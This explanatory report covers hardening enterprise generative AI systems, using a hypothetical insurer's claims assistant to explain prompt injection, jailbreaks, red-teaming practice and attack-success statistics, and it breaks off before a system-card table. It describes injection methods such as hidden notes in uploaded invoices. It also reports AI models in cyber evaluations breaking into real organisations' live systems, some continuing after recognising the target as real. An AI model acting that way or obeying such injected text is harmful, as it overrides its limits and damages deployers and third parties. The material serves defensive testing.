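# Hardening generative AI systems in enterprises: red-teaming, supply-chain audit, monitoring, kill switches and rollback

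## What a deployed generative AI system consists of and who controls each part

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code from patterns in large datasets. Companies use it to answer customers, summarise files and carry out small tasks such as issuing a refund. Hardening a generative AI system means looking for ways it can fail or be misused, and limiting the damage. The work starts before the system acts on real customers and data, and continues for as long as the system runs. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, does most of this work. Deployers often do not own the model at the centre of the system and instead get it from a supplier, meaning any outside party that provides a model, dataset, library, tool or hosting service.

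A deployed generative AI system includes more than a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats the AI as one component of a larger system of software and hardware. In a text system, that component is a large language model, which is a file of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the program that uses them can predict the next fragment of a text from everything before it. All of the model's output is predicted text, including an apology to a customer or a request to pay one.

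The system has several other parts besides the model. The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user input. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. The system fetches passages relevant to a question from it and adds them to the model's input. Tools are programs that the model's output can trigger, such as a database query or a payment, and credentials are the keys those programs require. Guardrails are filters or rules outside the model that check inputs, outputs or actions. Serving software connects all these parts and keeps the records.

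Published frameworks divide the system differently. Microsoft uses three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application around it, and the way people use it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the American research organisation MITRE, uses four elements: environment, platform, model and data. A finer list is more useful for hardening because parts in the same layer can have different owners and need different handling in an emergency.

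If the model's output also determines which tool runs next, the system is an agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, Claude, Anthropic's model, files an expense claim by reading photographs of receipts and submitting them one by one. When the company's system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, Claude asks the user whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

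### One request through a claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer has built a claims assistant for household policies. Its main model is a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's machines and is reached over an interface. A second, smaller model sorts uploaded documents into invoices, photographs and letters. This classifier is an open-weight model, meaning that the insurer could download the parameter files and run them on its own servers. A retrieval index holds the policies. A payment tool can send a policyholder up to £500 per claim, and anything larger goes to a human claims handler.

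Suppose a policyholder writes that a pipe has burst and attaches a plumber's invoice for £380. The serving software checks who she is and opens a record of the conversation. A guardrail scans her message. The classifier labels the attachment as an invoice, and the software extracts its text. It then fetches the clauses on water damage in her policy from the retrieval index. It must fetch only what she is allowed to see, because a model does not apply access controls to the data it receives, according to the *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services. Any passage in the model's input can appear in its answer.

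The software then combines the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the policy clauses, the invoice and the customer's message into one long text, which it sends to the supplier's machines. The model may return a reply or a structured request for a £380 payment on this claim. The model cannot move money, so the insurer's software reads the request, checks it and calls the payment tool with the insurer's own credential. The tool compares the amount with the limit, pays, and returns a confirmation, which the software adds to the text and sends to the model again. This time the model writes a message to the customer. An output guardrail checks the message, and the software delivers it and logs the whole exchange.

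The £500 limit is in the payment tool's code, which blocks any larger payment. The insurer could instead have told the model in the system prompt never to pay more than £500. That would probably work most of the time, but the model could still make a larger payment.

Even with the limit, the insurer's tool fits poorly with official advice. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad access. A tool that pays out money is hard to call low-risk, and the insurer set the limit to try to make it so. The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. Its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts,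 and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity.

### Three arrangements and who can act in each

The insurer's assistant combines a hosted model with an open-weight one. In a third common arrangement, a company buys ordinary business software with a built-in AI feature. AWS gives the example of a scheduling application that drafts meeting agendas. The buyer may never see the product's system prompt or learn which model it uses.

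The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, assigns responsibility for each part. Under the framework, the customer is responsible for the system prompt when it builds on a hosted platform or on its own infrastructure, and the application's developer is responsible for it in software the customer buys. In every case, the model provider is responsible for the model's built-in safety instructions, and the customer is responsible for what users type in.

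The table below covers who can act on each part, not who is responsible for it. The ability to act depends on where the part runs and who has access to it. Inspecting a part means looking inside it, and reversing it means returning it to an earlier version. Contracts can change individual entries.

| Part | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the deployer's machines | AI feature in bought software |
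|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Both test, log and stop; only the supplier inspects; the deployer reverses only if the supplier keeps the old version | Deployer: all five | Supplier: all five; deployer tests through the product |
| System prompt | Deployer: all five | Deployer: all five | Supplier: all five; deployer tests through the product |
| Retrieval store | Deployer: all five, if it keeps the index itself | Deployer: all five | Deployer inspects and withdraws its own documents; supplier does the rest |
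| Tools and credentials | Deployer: all five, unless it rents an agent platform | Deployer: all five | Supplier runs the tools; deployer can revoke access it granted and log calls to its own systems |
| Guardrails | Each party: all five on its own filters | Deployer: all five | Supplier: all five; deployer changes only the settings on offer |
| Serving software | Deployer: its application; supplier: the machines that run the model | Deployer: all five | Supplier: all five; deployer can switch the feature off if there is a switch |

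With a hosted model, the deployer can send test inputs, record its own calls and cut the connection, but it cannot inspect the model itself. An open-weight model gives the deployer every entry in its column of the table, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading the file of parameters. Kressel and colleagues call models "essentially opaque". They add that running confidential documents through a local model cannot leave traces in it as long as the parameters stay fixed. If the insurer trains its classifier further on customers' claims, it has to treat the file itself as confidential, because someone might extract the claims from it. The parts the supplier controls are also a source of risk. The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the American standards agency NIST, includes untraceable third-party components among its twelve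 risks.

Restoring an earlier version of a part does not undo what the part has already done. The insurer might restore last week's version of the payment tool within minutes and still have to recover money that the newer version paid into someone's bank account.

Microsoft advises companies to start with bought software because it demands the least responsibility and expertise from them. Microsoft itself sells such software. As the last column shows, a company that has handed over the work can do little on its own when something goes wrong. CoSAI lists limited visibility into model behaviour and dependence on the provider's safety systems among the risks. A company that runs everything itself must also build all its guardrails and monitoring.

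CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, yet it marks retrieved documents on a hosted platform as "Shared". These documents are one of the main ways for an attacker to reach the model, so a deployer would do well to settle in the contract who is accountable for them.

### Accidents and attacks

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. CoSAI cites a case of each. Air Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy, with no attacker involved. In the other case, a customer deliberately got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

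Accidents and attacks overlap a good deal. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts because its goal is to keep a system running. This accident leaves the system open to attack. For the insurer, a wrong payment of £400 costs the same whether the model misread a genuine invoice or an attacker doctored one, and the same spending limit caps both losses. Testing for them differs, though, because accidents occur at whatever rate ordinary customers trigger them, while an attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it.

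Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it in directly or hide it in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a plumber's invoice. It works because the system prompt, the policy clauses and the invoice all reach the model as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says the model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is a fragment of text.

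The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but the NCSC doubts that prompt injection has an equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the agency calls language-model systems "inherently confusable" and tells their owners to manage a residual risk that no product can remove. If the model can call tools, the agency equates the possible damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the claims assistant, that is £500 for each claim an attacker manages to open.

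A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its developer trained it to refuse or its deployer told it to refuse. The user who enters a jailbreak usually wants that output for themselves, whereas a hidden prompt injection works against the system's user or owner. The same text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

Responsibility for a successful attack rarely lies with one party. In CoSAI's example, a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation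 is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having an incident procedure. An insurer that builds its own assistant has the responsibilities of both the application developer and the deploying organisation.

### Five controls

A deployer has five main kinds of control over such a system, each of which answers a different question.

- Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries, and it answers how someone could make the system fail.
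- A supply-chain audit traces the outside models, data, software and services to their origins and checks them, which tells the company what it is really running.
- Monitoring of access patterns records who calls the system, when, how often, from where, and which data and tools each call reaches, so that the company knows who is using the system and for what.
- A kill switch lets an authorised person stop the system or part of it at once, and answers whether the company can halt harm already under way.
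- Change control with rollback keeps every change out of production until it has a record, a test, an approval and a way back, and answers what has changed and whether the company can undo it.

Red-teaming and the supply-chain audit begin before launch and continue, along with monitoring, kill switches and rollback, while the system runs. None of these practices began with AI. Long before language models existed, security teams attacked their own networks and read access logs, and software teams kept component lists and restored old versions. AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* recommends red-teaming, runtime monitoring, shutdown capabilities, recovery methods and records of the model version. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks because AI systems are IT systems.

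Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who rely on criteria from traditional IT may miss threats specific to AI. One reason is that outputs vary between identical runs. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and the serving software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that the system resists an attack. If an attack works on one try in fifty, a single test misses it 98% of the time, while an attacker who makes fifty independent tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

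Reviewers also cannot determine the model's behaviour by reading its code. They can find the line in the payment tool that sets the limit at £500, but no line determines how the model will interpret an ambiguous invoice. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) repeats a remark by the company's co-founder Chris Olah that such systems are grown more than built, in that researchers set the conditions for growth and cannot always predict what emerges. According to Anthropic, the software around the model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and those assumptions become outdated as models become more capable. A guardrail that the insurer wrote for last year's model may depend on a limitation that this year's model no longer has.

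## How red-teaming a deployed system works

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack its classified computer systems. The term's meaning became looser when companies began red-teaming generative AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers, found open questions about what the term covers, and warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

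A test of a deployed system is red-teaming when it is carried out by an adversary, a person or program that has a goal, such as obtaining a payment that the insurer does not owe, and chooses each attempt based on the last reply. The tester may still play someone harmless. Microsoft's red team plays scammers but also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). In one exercise, its testers talked to a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. The exercise was adversarial because the testers were looking for bad answers, even though the characters they played wanted help.

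Red-teaming overlaps with several other kinds of test, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark lets a company compare two models on equal terms, but it measures only the harms its makers anticipated. Red-teaming can explore other harms. For example, to find out whether a persuasive model could defraud people, Microsoft's red team connected the model to speech software and built an automated voice scammer as a proof of concept.

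Penetration testers look for ways into networks, servers and applications, mostly through technical flaws of known types. Red-teaming an AI system often includes some of this work. Microsoft's team found that one video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, which could let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a crafted file. A good penetration tester could have found this flaw, which had nothing to do with the model, but probably wouldn't have tried to talk the insurer's assistant into a payment.

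In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. The company gets many attackers cheaply but has little control over which goals they pursue, and they often work on the live system. A compliance audit compares documents and settings with written requirements. An auditor could confirm that the insurer has a payment limit and a procedure for reviewing it without trying to get around the limit.

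### Is a scan with a fixed list of prompts red-teaming?

Suppose the insurer buys a tool that sends 4,000 stored prompts to the assistant overnight and counts the replies that break a rule. This scan is a benchmark with hostile questions, or a regression test if the insurer repeats it after every change, though the seller may well call it red-teaming. It isn't red-teaming because it doesn't adapt to the assistant's replies. Prompt 2,000 is the same whether or not the first 1,999 came close to working. An automated tool that did adapt could qualify, because the definition allows a program to be the adversary.

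The scan does imitate one kind of attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums, and a person who pastes them in one after another behaves much like the scan. The scan becomes part of a red-team exercise when someone chooses the prompts to test for the harms this system could cause and follows up on the near misses.

Lists can also limit human testers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed a risk expert in China who tested a government chatbot against four to five thousand sensitive terms. He wrote his own prompts to get the chatbot to repeat the terms, so he was searching adversarially, but only for harms already on the list. A tester at a social media platform described a narrower process, in which each of the four people on his team watched a different set of keywords and their discussions never went beyond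 the assigned words.

### Harm list, threat model and rules of engagement

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and the second use is far riskier, so testers have to base their list of harms on the application. They can then narrow down the attacks according to the model's abilities. A large model can often read base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, and it may follow instructions written that way. A small model may not understand base64 at all, in which case testing for it wastes time.

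A threat model describes who might attack a system, what access they would have and what they would gain. The insurer's harm list and threat model for the claims assistant fit into one table of five attack goals.

| Attack goal | Attacker | Access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a loss that the policy does not cover | Policyholder | Own account, chat, uploads | Up to £500 per claim |
| Several payments for one loss, each below the limit | Policyholder | Own account, chat, uploads | Several times £500 |
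| Another customer's policy or claim details | Someone who has bought a cheap policy | Own account, chat | Material for identity fraud |
| A written promise of cover that does not exist | Policyholder | Own account, chat | An argument in a later dispute |
| A scam link in the assistant's reply to an honest customer | Dishonest repairer | An invoice that the customer uploads | The customer's bank details |

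The repairer in the last row never interacts with the assistant. None of the five attackers works for the insurer. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. The insurer should add at least one to the list, such as an employee who can edit documents in the retrieval index.

The rules of engagement are a written agreement on which systems the testers may touch, which accounts and data they use, when they stop and whom they call if something goes wrong. The insurer should also check the model supplier's terms, because a supplier may restrict attacks on its service. The rules need to protect the testers too. Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had to label graphic or pornographic output, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to step away from such material when they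 need to.

### Isolating the test environment

Red-teamers try to make a system do harm, so they must keep each test from affecting anyone outside it. Several AI companies failed to do this in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target and retrieving hidden information. Anthropic's prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by an outside testing company called Irregular, was connected to the internet. Neither company knew, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The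 two victims it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. One of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed computing environment). OpenAI's models did escape from a sandbox in July, through a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

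Such incidents were hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, in an environment built by the same testing company. The first review had relied on an automated search that missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

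Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them both to weak operational security and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In four of the runs, the model continued the attack after identifying the target as a real system in its written reasoning.

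Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a stricter procedure:

- The environment has no internet access by default. It connects only to the model's own interface, and the access keys stay outside it.
- The testers verify this before every evaluation. Under close supervision, they also have the model itself try to get out.
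- They confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent that cannot complete a task often looks for other routes.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and makes no claims about what the environment can reach.
- During the run, a monitor that has the scope of the exercise alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside it.

The insurer faces a smaller risk because the models in Anthropic's incidents ran without their usual cyber safeguards, on tasks that required them to break into systems. Anthropic does not apply these rules to customers who use its safeguarded models. But someone at the insurer could easily repeat the underlying mistake by copying the live configuration into the test environment and leaving a working credential in it. The test copy should contain invented policyholders and a payment tool that records requests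 without paying them, and it should have no route to the real email system. Before the first attack, someone should request a £1 payment to the insurer's own account and check that nothing arrives.

### Automated, human and indirect attacks

Automated probing is a sensible first step because it takes little effort and catches weaknesses that skilled testers would otherwise spend time finding. PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft's red team, provides stored prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt in another encoding, attack strategies, and scorers that evaluate the replies. In some of these strategies, a second model uses the target's reply to write the next attempt. garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, sends batches of mostly fixed probes for known weaknesses, runs detectors over the answers, and reports how often each probe succeeded. Both tools can repeat an attack many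 times, which helps because outputs vary between runs.

People still have to decide which harms matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of the system and judge unclear answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a scoring model works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Only someone who knows insurance claims can tell whether the assistant has misread a clause on water damage.

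Other testers have been more sceptical of automated tools. Ren and colleagues report that 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automation but avoided the available tools, which some called inaccurate or poor performers. One tester, who had too little convincing misinformation for his tests, did use ChatGPT to rewrite each piece in many versions. The complaints about the tools may be partly out of date, because the models that write and score attacks have improved a good deal since then.

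A human tester can spread an attack over a whole conversation so that each message looks harmless, and learn from the replies what the assistant will concede. To get a false promise of insurance cover, a tester might begin with general questions about burst pipes, get the assistant to agree to a broad definition of "sudden damage", and then ask it to confirm in writing that a slow leak counts.

Microsoft's team found that simple handmade techniques like this often work as well as, and sometimes better than, gradient-based attacks, which use the model's parameters to calculate an input that produces the attacker's chosen output. Gradient-based attacks usually need full access to the model, which neither the insurer nor its attackers have for the hosted one. In another Microsoft exercise, a model that accepted text and images usually refused illegal requests when they were typed but often complied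 when the testers laid the instructions over an image. The insurer should therefore test the photographs that customers upload as well as the chat.

A sensible first step in testing for indirect prompt injection is to hide a harmless request, such as a line asking the assistant to use an unusual word, in every channel the system reads, including the results that tools return. The tester sees which channels affect the output, then tries to achieve the attack goals through those channels.

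Such an attack can be one step in a longer attack. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to get the system to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the functions and data were in the surrounding application.

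### Severity, repair and retest

A severity rating takes into account how much damage an attack does, how much effort it needs and how often it works. Ordinary software flaws are usually reproducible and fairly easy to rate, but harmful text is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers may not know why a prompt worked or how likely it is to work again, and people may disagree about whether the output is harmful. The insurer can avoid some of these problems by rating findings in pounds lost and customer records exposed where possible.

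At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. They go through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 language models. Retests should also cover ordinary use, because a fix can cause new problems. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is only a performance unless someone tracks the findings, fixes them and verifies the fixes.

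Here is how the insurer's testers might write up one finding for the first goal in the table above. The figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A note in an uploaded invoice leads to payment of an uncovered claim |
| System | Test copy of the claims assistant, with the model, system prompt and payment tool versions of 3 March |
| Attacker | A policyholder whose policy does not cover water damage |
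| Procedure | The tester reports a burst pipe and uploads a plumber's invoice for £380. A note in small grey type, apparently from the insurer, states that the policy now covers water damage. |
| Result | The assistant requested the payment in 7 of 20 attempts. Without the note, it declined the claim in all 20. |
| Weakness | The model receives the invoice and the policy clauses as one text. The payment tool checks the amount but not the cover. |
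| Impact | Up to £500 per claim |
| Severity | High, because any policyholder who can edit a document could do it repeatedly |
| First repair | A guardrail rejects uploads that mention a change to a policy |
| First retest | With a reworded note, the assistant requested the payment in 4 of 20 attempts. The guardrail also rejected 2 of 50 genuine invoices. |
| Second repair | The insurer removes the guardrail. The payment tool now looks up the cover in the policy database and refuses any claim outside it. |
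| Second retest | The assistant requested the payment in 6 of 20 attempts, and the tool refused all six. All 50 genuine claims went through. |

The second repair works because the payment no longer depends on how the model reads an invoice, although the model is still as easy to fool. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and a check in the payment tool still works under that assumption. The finding is not quite closed, because the assistant might still tell the customer in writing that the policy covers water damage, which is the fourth goal in the insurer's table.

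### How organisations limit what a red team finds

Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a rare account of red-teaming on this scale, but they are describing their own company's products. They do not report how many flaws they found or how many the product teams repaired, so their paper is better evidence of how to run an exercise than of how much safer the products became.

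Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. Eleven said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it started just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and a late launch.

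Managers sometimes pressed testers to hold back. One contractor remembered that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the defenders, known as the blue team, win because it "would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another tester's team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

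Interviewees also described some less obvious pressures. Testers who worked closely with the developers tended to look for faults where they knew the developers had been working, which was where defences were already in place. A manager told one tester to skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed it. That assumption is unsafe, and an automated scan could have checked it with little effort. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her firm aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst. Red teams were also often junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

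Interviews with seventeen people in a single country, some recruited through others, cannot show how common any of this is. But the pressures they describe would exist in most companies with a launch date. The insurer could reduce them by starting red-teaming before the payment tool is built, and by having the red team report to someone other than the manager responsible for the launch. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development and research on the people who will use the system. Their interviewees gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting.

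Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that AI red-teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in models, while many failures come from how models, users, software and organisations interact. They want red-teaming to cover the whole system at every stage from the first idea to retirement, with model testing as one part of it. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the insurer, it would ask whether a language model should be able to trigger payments, a question testers would not reach by working through a list of prompts.

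Their paper makes an argument without new data, and its criticism doesn't fit every company. For example, about three quarters of the products Microsoft tested were applications, plugins or copilots. Still, the incidents of 2026 support the critics rather well. Anthropic's tests went wrong because of a combination of a model, a misleading prompt, an open network connection and a misunderstanding between two companies. Its pre-release audits of the models had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. Anthropic has since added to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope.

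## What red-team results can and cannot show

The note on the plumber's invoice got the insurer's testers a payment request in 7 of 20 attempts. That is an attack success rate of 35%, meaning the share of attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions. The number means little without five facts beside it:

- Goal: a request to pay a claim that the policy does not cover.
- Attacker's access: a policyholder's own account, with the chat and uploads but no view of the system prompt.
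- Attempts: 20 runs of one doctored invoice. Twenty different invoices would have tested something else.
- Judge: a program that checks whether the assistant requested the payment.
- Version: the model, system prompt and payment tool of 3 March, with the guardrails in force that day.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published attack success rates often omit how they were measured or compare unlike things. One study they re-examined reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. It drew 392 replies to each harmful request with its own method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that reply was harmful. The rival got one reply per request. A request that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the two percentages measure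 different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to an older open-weight model, Llama 2 7B. With 50 replies per request and a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though under a different judge.

Badly chosen prompts can also inflate an attack success rate. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids.

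### Repeated attempts and zero successes

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
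| 5% | 40% | 99% |

The same reasoning limits what a clean result can prove. If the true attack success rate is p, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%, which is about 3/n. After 20 failed attacks, the true rate could still be about 15%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. The bound also applies to other tests that find no errors. When all 50 genuine claims went through in the insurer's last retest, the true share of wrongly refused claims could still have been 6%.

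Real attack attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, in which a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

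A likely reason is that some attack goals are much harder to achieve than others. If attacks on one of ten goals succeed half the time and attacks on the other nine never do, the average success rate is 5%, but even 100 attempts at each goal will achieve only one of the ten. The formula can also underestimate success, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the next try.

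Dependence between trials also weakens the zero-success bound. If the insurer runs one harmless invoice 300 times, it learns a lot about that invoice but almost nothing about other invoices.

### Errors by the judge

A program can check whether the assistant requested a payment. Whether a reply amounts to a written promise of cover is a matter of interpretation, and testers often leave such questions to a second model. That judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. If the true attack success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

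true-positive rate × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α).

Suppose an attack on the insurer's assistant succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured success rate will be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. If the insurer then fixes the fault completely, the measured rate will still be 5%.

These errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured success rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target system and attack method. For the insurer, that would mean having a claims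 handler read a sample of the judge's positive and negative verdicts after each change of model.

### The agent-hijacking tests and the public competitions

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, describes a January 2025 experiment that measured how much the attack success rate depends on who writes the attacks. Agent hijacking is CAISI's name for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The testers ran an agent based on an October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, team chat and banking.

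That model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against it, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which the testers had not used to develop them. In a separate test of five malicious tasks, making 25 attempts at each task raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

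The model is long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to current models. The method is still useful because it kept the target fixed and changed only the attacks.

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than any company employs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%. On a selected subset of the competition's material, a single query was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the share was close to 100% for most models.

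*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They could try an attack before submitting it for judging, and the success rate would be 12.8% if measured against the 67,634 submissions instead.

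Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, and Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. All these figures would be higher if attacks counted as successful even when the assistant didn't hide them. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its 8.5% success rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for an insurer, which loses £380 whether or not the assistant mentions the payment.

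In some ways, the attack success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are probably too high for real life. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks that build up over several turns. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Gray Swan hosted the competition, and the paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested.

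The ranking of the models is more useful to a deployer than the absolute rates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that models differed sharply and that more capable ones were not uniformly safer. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that buys a library of stored attacks should ask which models those attacks have succeeded against.

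### Prompt-injection rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives separate success rates for three settings. The table shows the results with extended reasoning on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

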